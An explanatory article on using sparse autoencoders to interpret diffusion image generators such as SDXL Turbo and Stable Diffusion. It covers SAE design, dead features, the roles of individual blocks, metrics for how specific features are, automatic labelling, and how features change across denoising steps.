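# Sparse autoencoders for interpreting image generation models: what they find, what they cost, and whether their features transfer

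## What does a sparse autoencoder do inside an image generator?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activations of a larger network as sums of a few directions, chosen from a large learned set. In an image generator, an activation is the vector of numbers it computes at one layer for one position in the image. A person can make very little sense of the raw numbers but can interpret many of the learned directions. For example, *One-Step is Enough* (Surkov, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) found directions for tiger fur, beards and the spectator seats of sports venues in SDXL Turbo, a fast version of the generator Stable Diffusion XL.

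The method came from research on language models, where Bricken et al. and Cunningham et al. used it in 2023 to extract readable features. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour et al. trained a dictionary of 16 million features on OpenAI's GPT-4, and early studies of image generators built on their recipe.

### From noise to image

Most text-to-image generators are diffusion models, which learn to undo the addition of noise. During training, the designers take an image $x$, mix it with random noise $\epsilon$, and train the network to predict the noise from the mixture. In the notation of Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*:

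$$z = \alpha x + \sigma \epsilon, \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert \epsilon_\theta(z) - \epsilon \rVert^2$$

The weights $\alpha$ and $\sigma$ set how much image and how much noise the mixture contains, and training covers the full range from nearly clean images to nearly pure noise.

Generating a new image reverses this process, starting from pure noise. At each denoising step, the network predicts the noise in the current mixture. The sampling formula removes that noise to get a rough estimate of the finished image, $(z - \sigma\epsilon_\theta)/\alpha$, then uses the estimate to compute a slightly cleaner mixture for the next step. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes this as refinement from coarse to fine, with structure and detail growing more coherent as the noise is removed.

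Large generators rarely do this on pixels. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) moved the denoising into a compressed "latent" space, which a separate autoencoder produces by shrinking the image, and according to *Generative Models* (2026) nearly all modern large image and video generators now work there. (That autoencoder has nothing to do with the sparse kind. It compresses whole images, whereas an SAE usually expands single activations.)

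A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, which Stable Diffusion brings into the image through cross-attention layers. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) explains that each image position supplies a query, and each text vector supplies a key and a value. The position then receives a mix of the values, weighted by how well its query matches each key. A patch that is turning into a dog can therefore draw more on the word "dog" than on the word "beach".

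On its own this often gives images that follow the prompt loosely. Ho and Salimans introduced classifier-free guidance as a way to trade variety for quality. While training the network they replace the prompt with an empty token at random, so that one network learns to predict noise both with and without a prompt $c$. At generation time they run it both ways and exaggerate the difference:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z) + \gamma\,\bigl(\epsilon_\theta(z, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z)\bigr)$$

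At $\gamma = 0$ the prompt has no effect, and at $\gamma = 1$ the formula gives the ordinary prompted prediction. Values above 1 can make images follow the prompt more closely but reduce their diversity (*A Tutorial on Diffusion Theory*, 2026). Guidance takes two passes through the network at every denoising step, so there are two sets of activations on which an SAE could be trained. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (Yeung, Poduval and colleagues, 2026) records only the prompted pass in Stable Diffusion 1.5.

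### U-Nets, transformers and distilled models

Image generators use one of two architectures for denoising. The older one, the U-Net, shrinks the image representation through a series of blocks, passes it through a bottleneck, and enlarges it again. Text enters through cross-attention at several resolutions. SDXL Turbo has 11 transformer blocks with cross-attention, spread across the shrinking path, the bottleneck, and the enlarging path. Because the blocks work at different resolutions, they are natural places to look for a division of labour.

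*Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (2022) replaced the U-Net with a plain transformer, the architecture behind language models. This diffusion transformer (DiT) cuts the latent image into patches, turns each patch into a vector, and sends all the vectors through a stack of blocks of equal width. *Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via μP* (2025) describes DiTs as having replaced U-Nets in advanced diffusion models. A common variant, the multimodal diffusion transformer, keeps separate parameters for image and text vectors but lets both kinds attend to each other in joint attention layers. FLUX.1, a 12-billion-parameter generator from Black Forest Labs, is one. It also predicts a velocity, the direction in which the mixture of image and noise should move, where older models predict the noise, though the generation loop looks much the same.

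The basic loop is slow because the whole network has to run at every step. Distillation shortens it by training a student generator to reproduce a slower teacher generator's output in a few steps or only one. Lai and colleagues point out that the aim is fewer steps, not necessarily a smaller network. *Adversarial Diffusion Distillation* (2023) introduced the method behind SDXL Turbo, which trains the student against two signals: the teacher's denoising and a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell the student's images from real ones. The student outperformed the original SDXL in a comparison where the student ran for four steps and SDXL ran for 50. The approach is still in use, and *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* (2026) lists several descendants, including a one-step video generator.

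Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) explain in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* that FLUX.1 Schnell is distilled to need fewer steps and can generate an image in one, while FLUX.1 Dev is distilled for guidance and still needs at least 20. One-step generators are convenient for SAE work because each position in the image yields a single activation per layer, rather than a sequence of activations across steps.

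### Why single neurons are hard to read

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so an activation often can't be interpreted one neuron at a time by collecting the images each neuron responds to strongly and looking for what they share. The leading explanation is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. If a layer has 1,280 numbers per position and the generator has to represent many thousands of visual properties, the layer can't give each property its own neuron, but it can give each one a direction if the directions are allowed to overlap.

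An example from Shi and colleagues shows how features can overlap without interfering. Three feature directions lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, and only the first feature is active, with strength $t$. The activation's projections onto the three directions are $t$, $-t/2$ and $-t/2$. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the last two and recovers the first feature exactly, so two dimensions can represent three features. But if all three are active with equal strength, their vectors sum to zero, and no method can distinguish this from no features being active. Superposition therefore works only when few features are active at once. This is plausible for images, since any one patch shows only a small part of what images can contain.

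A space with more dimensions has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions. Surkov and colleagues cite a mathematical result that a space of $d$ dimensions can hold at least $\exp(d\varepsilon^2/8)$ unit vectors, with the dot product of any two no greater than $\varepsilon$ (perpendicular vectors score 0, identical ones 1). For $d = 1{,}280$ and $\varepsilon = 0.3$, that is at least about 1.8 million directions.

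It is less certain how much real generators use this room. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated the effect in very small networks and says it is unclear what generalises to real ones. A neuron that responds to several features does not prove superposition either. Shi and colleagues give the example of two perpendicular feature directions rotated by 45 degrees, so that each neuron responds to both features even though the directions do not overlap and no information is lost. With either rotation or superposition, it is better to look for directions than for neurons, but only superposition requires more directions than the activation has numbers.

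### The autoencoder itself

An SAE tries to find those directions from a large collection of recorded activations, with no labels. It has two parts. The encoder turns an activation $h$ of length $d$ into a list $s$ of $n$ feature strengths, and the decoder turns the strengths back into an approximate activation $h'$:

$$s = \phi\bigl(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\bigr), \qquad h' = W_{\text{dec}}\,s + b_{\text{pre}}$$

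Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ measures how well the activation matches one feature. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that feature's direction, usually with length 1, and the columns together form the dictionary. The two $b$ terms are learned offsets, and $\phi$ is the function that makes the list sparse. The ratio $n/d$ is the expansion factor, which is 4 for activations of length 1,280 and a dictionary of 5,120 features.

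Training adjusts the SAE's parameters to make the reconstruction error $\lVert h - h' \rVert^2$ small. This is not enough by itself, because an SAE with more features than the activation has numbers could copy its input. So designers also limit how many features may be active at once. Ideally the loss would include a penalty for each active feature, but the number of active features changes in whole steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gradient descent can't reduce it directly. SAE variants differ mainly in how they get around this problem.

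The original recipe uses a ReLU for $\phi$ and adds an L1 penalty, $\lambda \sum_i s_i$, on the total strength of the features. This pushes weak features to zero, but it also weakens the ones that remain. If a single feature should have strength $a$, the penalised loss $(a - s)^2 + \lambda s$ is lowest at $s = a - \lambda/2$, so the SAE always underestimates it. Gao and colleagues avoided this shrinkage with TopK, which needs no penalty because it keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets all others to zero, with $k$ chosen directly by the designer. However, TopK gives a patch of empty sky as many features as a face. A variant called BatchTopK relaxes this by fixing only the average number of features over a batch of activations.

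JumpReLU, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, proposed, gives every feature its own learned threshold $\theta$:

$$\phi_\theta(t) = \begin{cases} t & \text{if } t > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A score above the threshold passes through at full strength, which avoids shrinkage. Training penalises the number of active features directly, using an approximate gradient where the true one is missing. On activations from the language model Gemma 2 9B, this design reconstructed better at a given sparsity than the other recent designs tested, including TopK. Even so, most work on image generators has used TopK or its relatives. Surkov and colleagues and Shabalin and colleagues use TopK, and Yeung and colleagues use BatchTopK.

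### A worked example

In a small example without offsets, the activation is $h = (3, 4)$ and the dictionary has three directions: $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. The encoder scores each direction by its dot product with $h$, which gives 3, 4 and $3 \times 0.6 + 4 \times 0.8 = 5$. TopK with $k = 1$ keeps only the third feature, so the decoder returns $5 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4)$, which matches $h$ exactly.

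Without the third direction, the best single choice is the second, which gives $(0, 4)$ and a squared error of $3^2 = 9$; the first would leave an error of 16. Using both would bring the error to zero, because together they can reach every point in the plane. The third direction only shortens the description, from two features to one. If the pattern $(3, 4)$ recurs across many images because it stands for one thing, the shorter description is also easier to read.

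The rule for selecting features matters as much as the dictionary. If all three features stayed active at their scores, the decoder would return $(6, 8)$, with a squared error of 25, the same as if it returned $(0, 0)$. Under an L1 penalty with $\lambda = 1$, the best solution again uses only the third direction, but the penalty shrinks its strength to 4.5. This shrinkage alone causes a squared error of 0.25.

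But a larger dictionary is not necessarily better. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide dictionary with $k = 1$ could reconstruct everything perfectly by covering the space with directions, but would be "completely structure-less and uninteresting". A low reconstruction error shows that the dictionary fits the activations, but not that its directions correspond to anything in the generator.

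### Measuring the fit, and features that die

The usual measure of fit is explained variance, which compares the SAE's error with the error of always guessing the average activation $\bar h$:

$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\sum \lVert h - h' \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2}$$

The fraction of variance explained is 1 for an SAE that reconstructs activations perfectly and 0 for one that does no better than predicting the average. In the toy case, if the average were zero, the two-direction dictionary with one active feature would score $1 - 9/25 = 0.64$ on that vector. Wider dictionaries also score higher on real activations. In one block of SDXL Turbo, with ten features active, Surkov and colleagues measured 62.8% for a dictionary of 640 features, half the length of the activation, and 73.7% for one of 5,120. Some papers instead report the complement, the fraction of variance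 unexplained.

Wide dictionaries tend to develop dead features, which never make the top $k$. Such a feature contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so it receives no gradient and cannot improve. Gao and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it had not been active over 10 million tokens, the pieces of text a language model reads. Without countermeasures, they found that up to 90% of a dictionary's features died. Dead features make the reconstruction worse and waste computation during training.

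Their remedy is to initialize the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and to add an auxiliary loss that trains the dead features. The live features leave a reconstruction error $e = h - h'$. The SAE uses only the highest-scoring dead features to build an approximation $\hat e$ of that error, and the auxiliary loss is a small multiple of $\lVert e - \hat e \rVert^2$. This gives the dead features a gradient that trains them to capture what the live features miss. With both measures, only 7% of the features in the 16-million-feature GPT-4 dictionary were dead. The technique remains standard, and *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) adapts it to dictionaries that span several layers.

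*SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests SAEs on artificial data, found that dead features persisted at low numbers of active features even with the auxiliary loss on. Many of these features did activate occasionally, but too rarely to be detected within the counting window. The reported share of dead features therefore depends partly on the length of that window.

### From vectors to heat maps

At each layer, an image generator produces a grid of activations, one per position, whereas a language model produces one per token. Researchers apply the same SAE encoder to each position separately, which gives a grid of strengths for each feature. They can then enlarge this grid to the size of the picture and lay it over the picture as a heat map that shows where the feature is active.

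The toy dictionary can show this on an image with four positions, again with $k = 1$:

| Position | Activation | Scores on the three directions | Feature kept | Strength of third feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | (3, 4) | 3, 4, 5 | third | 5 |
| Top right | (0, 2) | 0, 2, 1.6 | second | 0 |
| Bottom left | (6, 8) | 6, 8, 10 | third | 10 |
| Bottom right | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0.6 | first | 0 |

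The last column is the third feature's heat map. It lights up the left side of the image, most strongly at the bottom.

In the SDXL Turbo blocks that Surkov and colleagues examined, the grid is 16 by 16, so a dictionary of 5,120 features produces about 1.3 million strengths per block for a single image. At most 2,560 of these are above zero when $k = 10$. The maps are coarse, because each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels of a 512 by 512 image. A map shows where a feature is active, which is often but not always where the thing it stands for appears, because the generator's attention layers mix information between positions. An activation on the left of the image may carry information about something on the right.

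Averaging a feature's strength over the grid gives one number per image. Researchers rank thousands of generated images by that number, look at the highest-ranked images, and use the heat maps to see where the feature is strongest in each one. They then give the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ a name based on what they see, such as "tiger texture".

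## What features have been found in Stable Diffusion models?

Researchers have found features in Stable Diffusion models for objects, parts of objects, textures, drawing styles and some vaguer properties. One feature, for example, makes a picture look more "evil". Most of the detailed evidence comes from the SDXL Turbo study by Surkov and colleagues, who trained separate sparse autoencoders on four blocks of the generator and found that the blocks have different functions. They found the images where a feature is active and then switched it on or off, a basic procedure that is older than modern diffusion models.

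### Earlier attempts

In the late 2010s, many leading image generators were generative adversarial networks (GANs), which turn a random vector into an image in a single pass and learn by training against a discriminator. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, examined the individual units of GANs that generate scenes such as kitchens and churches. A unit here is one channel of a layer, so it produces a grid of activations over the image. They enlarged each grid to the size of the image and kept the area above a threshold. They then compared this area with the pixels that a segmentation model, a network that labels every pixel with an object, had marked as a table, a sofa and so on. Their score was the intersection over union (IoU):

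$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{pixels in both areas}}{\text{pixels in at least one area}}$$

One unit in a dining-room GAN matched tables with an IoU of 0.34, even though the tables differed in colour, material and viewpoint. If the area where the unit is active and the area covered by tables are the same size, this score means that about half of each overlaps the other.

A unit might be active where tables appear without helping to produce them, so Bau and colleagues also set units to zero to remove an object, or to a fixed value to insert one, and measured how much of the object disappeared or appeared. Objects usually depended on several units, so they used optimisation to find the set with the largest effect. Turning off 20 of the 512 units in one layer removed most of the people, curtains and windows from generated conference rooms. Tables and chairs shrank but rarely vanished, perhaps because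 the GAN had learned to always include them in conference rooms. Turning on 20 door units added doors to buildings, in a size and style that suited each building, but had no effect in the sky or on trees. So an intervention can fail even if the units represent the object, because later layers suppress the change.

What the units matched also varied with depth. In a GAN with 14 convolutional layers, the first layer had almost no units that matched objects. Layers 4 to 7 had many that matched objects and their parts, and from layer 10 onwards the units matched materials, edges and colours.

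Many units had no clear meaning, though. Five to nine people described each of the 512 units in one layer of a living-room GAN, and at least half of the descriptions agreed on a word for only 201 units. The method could also only label units with objects on the segmentation model's list, so one unit that consistently responded to white bars at the top and bottom of the image got no label. An SAE doesn't require such a list, and it can find directions that don't correspond to any single unit.

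*Interpreting and Steering Features in Images* (Daujotas, 2024) describes an early SAE for image generation, trained on vectors that a generator can take as input. The vectors come from CLIP, an image-text model that gives a picture and a matching caption similar vectors. The diffusion model Kandinsky 2.2 can generate a picture from a CLIP image vector. The SAE had 163,840 features and was trained on the CLIP vectors of 1.4 million images, each of length 1,280. It explained 88% of the variance, but about 65% of its features were dead. The 88% is hard to judge because the post does not give the number of features active per image. The live features included ones for golden retrievers, "two of something", image borders and times of day.

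To see what a feature does, Daujotas added it to a fixed template at 7.5 times the highest activation in the data and generated a picture, called an icon. A human reviewer judged that 88% of 200 random icons clearly showed the feature's effect. Google's Gemini then labeled features from their icons and the images that activated them most strongly, and the reviewer rated 63% of 200 random labels as good or great. So people could often see what a feature did even when the automatic label was poor. CLIP gives one vector for the whole picture, so these features have no heat maps. They also describe the generator's input, not its internal processing.

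In *H-Space Sparse Autoencoders*, Ijishakin, Ang and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the bottleneck of the diffusion model's U-Net, often called h-space. They found that changing a single SAE feature at a single denoising step could meaningfully change the finished image. However, an SAE trained only on the bottleneck can't show what each of the network's other blocks does.

### Choosing what to decompose in SDXL Turbo

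The names of SDXL Turbo's 11 cross-attention blocks give the path, the stage and the position within the stage, counting from zero, so up.0.1 is the second transformer block in the first stage of the enlarging path. Surkov and colleagues removed the contribution of each block in turn and looked at how the images changed. They later measured the change with LPIPS, which estimates how different two images look to people and is 0 for identical images. These are the averages over 20 random prompts:

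| Block removed | LPIPS | Dictionary trained? |
|---|---|---|
| down.1.0 | 0.185 | no |
| down.1.1 | 0.161 | no |
| down.2.0 | 0.194 | no |
| down.2.1 | 0.512 | yes |
| mid.0 | 0.345 | yes |
| up.0.0 | 0.395 | yes |
| up.0.1 | 0.521 | yes |
| up.0.2 | 0.281 | no |
| up.1.0 | 0.252 | no |
| up.1.1 | 0.217 | no |
| up.1.2 | 0.254 | no |

The four chosen blocks have the highest scores of the U-Net blocks with cross-attention to the prompt. However, three of the convolutional blocks, which lack this cross-attention, scored above 0.7. The four dictionaries therefore leave out parts of the network that affect the image at least as much as the blocks they cover.

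Each transformer block adds its output to the residual stream, the running vector that the network keeps for each position. Surkov and colleagues trained the SAEs on this addition, or update, at row $i$ and column $j$ of the grid:

$$\Delta h_{ij} = h^{\text{out}}_{ij} - h^{\text{in}}_{ij}$$

The researchers trained on each block's update because they wanted to know what each block is responsible for. The residual stream after a block also includes what earlier blocks added, so a dictionary trained on the stream at up.0.1 might contain a feature for kitchens even if down.2.1 had added all the information about kitchens. Training on the update limits the dictionary to features of what up.0.1 itself adds. The update still combines the contributions of ten transformer layers within the block, so it doesn't show which layer produced a feature.

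They trained one SAE per block and shared it across all 256 positions, using updates recorded while SDXL Turbo generated images in one step from a large set of captions. Their first working SAEs used TopK with $k = 10$ and 5,120 features, an expansion factor of 4. They followed Gao and colleagues' recipe for avoiding dead features, including the auxiliary loss, and no features were dead after training. Daujotas took no measures against dead features, but also used an expansion factor 32 times as large and far fewer training vectors, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference prevented dead features.

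Surkov and colleagues later preferred $k = 160$ for editing images, but most of their published examples and quality scores come from the SAEs with $k = 10$. They note that such choices affect the types of features an SAE finds and how fine-grained those features are.

### Looking at a feature in several ways

Heat maps and the most strongly activating images suggest what a feature might mean. For example, Surkov and colleagues named two up.0.0 features "glass stems" and "roof edges" after the image regions where they were active. But the images often fit several explanations. The top images for feature 4977 in up.0.1 include a white tiger in the snow, a tiger next to a bottle and a mural of a tiger, so the feature could stand for the animal, its face or its stripes.

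To narrow this down, they changed the feature during generation. If $f$ is the feature's direction and $A_{ij}$ is the amount to add at each position, the new update is:

$$\Delta h'_{ij} = \Delta h_{ij} + A_{ij} f$$

Using the feature's own heat map for $A$ strengthens or weakens the feature where it is already active, while a hand-drawn mask adds it somewhere new. Surkov and colleagues placed feature 4977, which they described as a "tiger texture" feature, over a pirate's face and a cat's fur. Feature 4955 also supports the idea that up.0.1 has features for patterns. Its top images include an African wild dog, a woman in a leopard-print top and an ottoman with an animal print, which share a kind of pattern but no object.

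The intervention adds the direction to the original update and changes nothing else. Replacing the whole update with the SAE's reconstruction would also change the image through reconstruction error, making the feature's own effect harder to identify.

Surkov and colleagues also activated features on an empty prompt, which gives some idea of what each feature contributes on its own. In down.2.1, the resulting images often resembled the feature's top images, whereas in up.0.1 they looked like textures. In up.0.0, they saw no connection between the empty-prompt images and the top images. A feature for the edge of a roof may produce nothing recognizable without a building to attach it to, much as Bau and colleagues could add a door to a wall but not to the sky.

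A feature may also represent a place in the image. SDXL Turbo's transformer blocks receive no explicit encoding of position, but simple linear classifiers predicted a vector's row and column from the input to each of the four blocks with 96% to 99% accuracy. Position information is therefore available to the blocks, though this doesn't show that any particular feature uses it.

### How the blocks divide the work

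Removing down.2.1 changed the composition of the whole image, including the size, orientation and framing of objects. The up.0.1 block seemed to add most of the colours and textures. Removing up.0.0 took away local details but left the composition mostly intact. The effect of removing mid.0 was hard to describe. Users of Stable Diffusion XL already called down.2.1 the "composition" block and up.0.1 the "style" block, and the dictionaries let researchers check these names against thousands of individual features.

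In the down.2.1 block, one feature turns images into cartoons, another is active for riders on horses, and feature 2301 makes subjects look evil. The images that activate feature 2301 most strongly include an animated man with white hair and a character with horns. In up.0.0, feature 1941 affects ears, and Surkov and colleagues added it to a cat's ears. The up.0.1 dictionary has features for tiger, giraffe and leopard patterns.

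Surkov and colleagues also compared the blocks with three measurements:

- For texture, they activated each feature on an empty prompt and computed the CLIP similarity between the image and the word "texture".
- For colour, they computed the average colour of the regions where a feature was active and then the average distance of the pixels from it. The distance adds up the differences in red, green and blue, so it can be at most 765, and a low value means that the regions have similar colours.
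- For locality, they strengthened or weakened a feature and used the same distance to measure how much the image changed inside and outside the area where the feature was active.

| Block | Texture score | Colour distance | Change inside, strength +10 | Change outside, strength +10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | 0.16 | 86.2 | 128.9 | 105.6 |
| mid.0 | 0.14 | 84.7 | 59.9 | 29.8 |
| up.0.0 | 0.18 | 86.3 | 88.6 | 37.1 |
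| up.0.1 | 0.20 | 73.8 | 98.9 | 34.7 |
| Random images | 0.13 | 90.7 | – | – |

(The paper's caption gives the inside and outside figures in the opposite order. Its text says that the up.0.0 and up.0.1 features have a stronger effect inside the active area, and the table here follows the text.)

The up.0.1 block has the highest texture score and the lowest colour distance, as expected of a style block. Its texture score is even higher than the 0.18 for a set of real texture photographs, but this probably reflects the score more than the features, since an image made from a single feature contains little besides texture. The colour result is real but modest. The average distance for up.0.1 is 12 points lower than for down.2.1, but the standard deviation across its features is 20.6, so many of them are no more tied to a colour than those in the other blocks.

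The blocks differ more clearly in how local their features' effects are. At strength +10, an up.0.1 feature changes the image 2.8 times as much inside its active area as outside, and an up.0.0 feature 2.4 times as much. For down.2.1, the ratio is only 1.2. This is consistent with down.2.1 setting the composition, because moving or resizing one object affects everything around it. But down.2.1 also comes earlier in the network, so more layers after it can spread a local change across the image, and part of the difference may come from its position rather than the kind of features it has.

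The role of mid.0 remains unclear. Its features change the image least, and its dictionary also fits worst, explaining 58.8% of the variance at $k = 10$ compared with 73.7% for down.2.1. Some of its features look simple, with top images that all show ceiling fans, kitchens or car dashboards. Others look mixed, such as one whose top images include an old painting of a man in uniform, a model in a sweatshirt with a green panel and the Statue of Liberty. Surkov and colleagues suggested the names "inside" and "highest in a group" for two mid.0 features, which would mean they represent relations between things more than the things themselves. *Unboxing SDXL Turbo*, the project's demo page, proposes that the block assigns "low-level abstract semantics", but the phrase is too vague to test.

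The scheme fits less well with a result from Surkov and colleagues' image-editing benchmark. Their ranking rarely selected features from down.2.1, although that block had strong effects when they edited images by hand.

Other diffusion models also show signs of such a division. *Revelio* (Kim, 2025) describes an earlier analysis of Stable Diffusion that used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most. In that analysis, intermediate features marked similar regions across different objects, while early layers held fine detail. The analysis used only 20 images of human-like figures, and Kim trained sparse autoencoders on diffusion features to study the question more widely.

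### Do the images behind a feature have something in common?

If a feature stands for one thing, the images that activate it should resemble one another. Surkov and colleagues called this specificity. For each feature, they took the 5% of images that activated it most, drew ten of them at random, and averaged the CLIP similarity over all pairs. They did the same for the block's neurons and for PCA directions. The results for down.2.1 were:

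| Images selected by | Average CLIP similarity |
|---|---|
| Same prompt | 0.89 |
| SAE features | 0.76 |
| First 50 PCA directions | 0.66 |
| Neurons | 0.65 |
| First 100 PCA directions | 0.64 |
| First 500 PCA directions | 0.61 |
| All PCA directions | 0.58 |
| Random choice | 0.57 |

On a scale where random images score 0 and images from the same prompt score 1, the SAE features score about 0.6 and the neurons 0.25. The first 50 PCA directions score only slightly higher than the neurons, and larger sets of PCA directions score lower. The advantage of SAEs probably comes from their sparse, overcomplete dictionary rather than from looking for directions in general.

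The advantage was smaller in the other blocks. SAE features scored 0.74 in up.0.0 and 0.73 in up.0.1, while neurons scored 0.67 and 0.66. The gap was smallest in mid.0, where SAE features scored 0.70 and neurons 0.67.

A high specificity score shows that the images that activate a feature most strongly are alike, but not what they have in common. Ten product photographs on a white background may score well because of the background, the product or both. The score also leaves out weaker activations, where a feature may respond to other things. It depends on CLIP's measure of similarity too, and CLIP may give a low similarity to pictures of a dog and an ottoman with the same animal print, although a pattern feature should be active in both. This could be one reason the blocks for details and style score lower than down.2.1.

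The down.2.1 features also vary around their average, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The images for a feature two standard deviations below the average are about as varied as a random selection.

### Automatic labels

The four dictionaries together have 20,480 features, too many to name by hand. For down.2.1, Surkov and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o write the labels. They showed it five images in which the feature was inactive, a series with rising activation, and then the five images that activated the feature most. They paired the activating images with copies in which the inactive regions were faded out, to show where the feature was active. They asked GPT-4o to reason about what the images had in common and then answer in at most 15 words.

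Labels for the first ten features include luxury kitchen interiors, monumental buildings, ornamental brooches, wooden textures and eyewear. Others describe activities or arrangements, such as handling objects or groups of people. One label, "Concept of containment or organized enclosure", is so broad that it is hard to disprove.

To check the labels, Surkov and colleagues measured the CLIP similarity between each label and the feature's top images. The average was 0.21, compared with 0.12 for random images. Images that SDXL Turbo generated from the labels reached 0.25, so 0.21 is fairly close to the practical maximum. This check is not very strict, because GPT-4o wrote the labels after seeing images of the same kind.

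The empty-prompt images are a better test because GPT-4o had not seen them. Their similarity to the labels was 0.19. For down.2.1, this is good evidence that a label based on where a feature is active also describes, on average, what the feature produces when switched on alone.

The labels for the other three blocks were unsatisfactory, which Surkov and colleagues attribute to the features' subtler effects. In up.0.0, for example, the top images for the "roof edges" feature come from prompts about birdhouses and garages, and those for "glass stems" come from prompts about wine glasses. A model that sees these images will tend to name the whole object, though the feature covers only part of it. In up.0.1, the shared property may be a colour or pattern that appears on unrelated objects. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a newer model might do better with the same images. Without satisfactory labels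 for these blocks, the study could compute label-based scores only for down.2.1.

### Is a feature active when it should be?

A feature's specificity is how consistently the images that activate it show a given concept, and its sensitivity is how reliably it activates when that concept is present. A sneaker feature that responded to only one brand would have excellent specificity but poor sensitivity.

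For each down.2.1 feature, Surkov and colleagues searched 1.5 million captions for the 100 closest in meaning to its label. They generated images from these captions and counted how often the feature was active:

| Share of the image where the feature is active | Images from matching prompts | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| More than 0% | 60% | 6% |
| More than 10% | 40% | 0.3% |
| More than 30% | 27% | 0.1% |

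The features respond to their concepts, since they are ten times as likely to be active for a matching prompt as for a random one. But the first row's criterion is easy to meet, because a feature only has to be active at one of the 256 positions. The stricter rows are hard to compare across features. A feature for eyewear may work perfectly and still cover less than a tenth of most pictures, whereas a feature for kitchen interiors should cover more. Features also varied, with a standard deviation of 32 percentage points around the average of 60%.

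The missing 40% could have several causes other than poor features, and the test does not distinguish between them. A label may be wrong or too broad, the closest captions may not be very close, and SDXL Turbo sometimes leaves out things mentioned in the prompt. With TopK at $k = 10$, a relevant feature that ranks eleventh at a position counts as inactive, even if its score is only slightly below the tenth's. Several features can also cover parts of the same concept, so that one is active for running shoes and another for canvas sneakers.

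Using a single down.2.1 feature as a detector would therefore be risky. When the sneaker feature is active, the image probably contains something like sneakers, but an inactive feature is much weaker evidence that sneakers are absent.

### Features in the text encoder

Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs on several kinds of vision model in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, they trained the SAE on the second-to-last layer of the text encoder rather than on the U-Net, using one vector for each token of the prompt. The features describe how the model represents the text before image generation starts, so their activations can be located in the prompt but not shown as heat maps over the image.

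They first checked which words in a set of image captions activated each feature, and kept only the features that responded to nouns, adjectives and adverbs, about 10% of the dictionary. They then generated images with and without each remaining feature and asked the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL for keywords describing the difference. An automatic ranking chose one keyword as the feature's label, favouring keywords that few features shared. The labels included "desert", "neon", "blonde hair", "elderly" and "cartoon character", but also "creative expression", which could describe almost any change.

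This procedure names a feature after its effect on the image, whereas Surkov and colleagues named down.2.1 features after the images that activate them. Naming features by their effects is useful for editing images, but it gives less reason to think that a feature represents the same thing when an ordinary prompt activates it.

To test the labels, Olson and colleagues added features to 100 combinations of prompt and attribute and compared the images with the text using CLIP:

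| Image | Text | CLIP similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original prompt | 0.264 |
| Steered | Original prompt | 0.216 |
| Steered | Original prompt plus label | 0.228 |

The steered images matched the prompt better when it included the label, by a statistically significant but small 0.012. Steering lowered the match with the original prompt by 0.048. The features therefore moved the images towards their labels but removed some of what the user had asked for. The table doesn't compare the original image with the prompt plus the label, so one can't tell how much of the 0.012 comes from steering and how much from the longer text.

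Olson and colleagues had less success with Stable Diffusion 3.5, which combines three text encoders. They trained an SAE on the encoders' joint output and found some features that were consistently active, but many had no clear meaning. The model was also much harder to steer.

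## How do features change as an image is denoised?

Most of the features described so far come from SDXL Turbo running in a single step. An ordinary generator such as Stable Diffusion 1.5 typically runs its network about 50 times per image, so each position has about 50 activations per layer instead of one, and different features are active at different steps. Experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.4 suggest that layout forms in the first steps and style around the middle, and that little except fine texture can change near the end. Researchers agree less on how to train an SAE on activations from many steps.

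### One position, fifty activations

Activations are similar from one denoising step to the next, but they do change. In the middle block of Stable Diffusion 1.5, Yeung and colleagues found an early phase lasting roughly the first 10 to 15 of 50 steps, followed by a longer phase in which the activations differ mainly in scale.

*TA-SAE* (2026) defines two ways an SAE can go wrong on such a sequence. In temporal feature absorption, a feature keeps reconstructing the activations well while its meaning changes during denoising. It might represent any round outline early on and wheels later. In temporal feature splitting, a concept moves from one feature to another, so a horse activates one feature at the start and a different one at the end. Explained variance can't reveal either problem because it measures only how well the SAE reconstructs the activations.

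Something like splitting does occur. *SharedSAE* (2026) found that the overlap between the top five features for a concept in the down.2.1 block fell from 0.746 to 0.485 during denoising. This isn't necessarily a fault in the dictionary, since two features would be correct if the generator represents a blurry horse and a finished horse differently.

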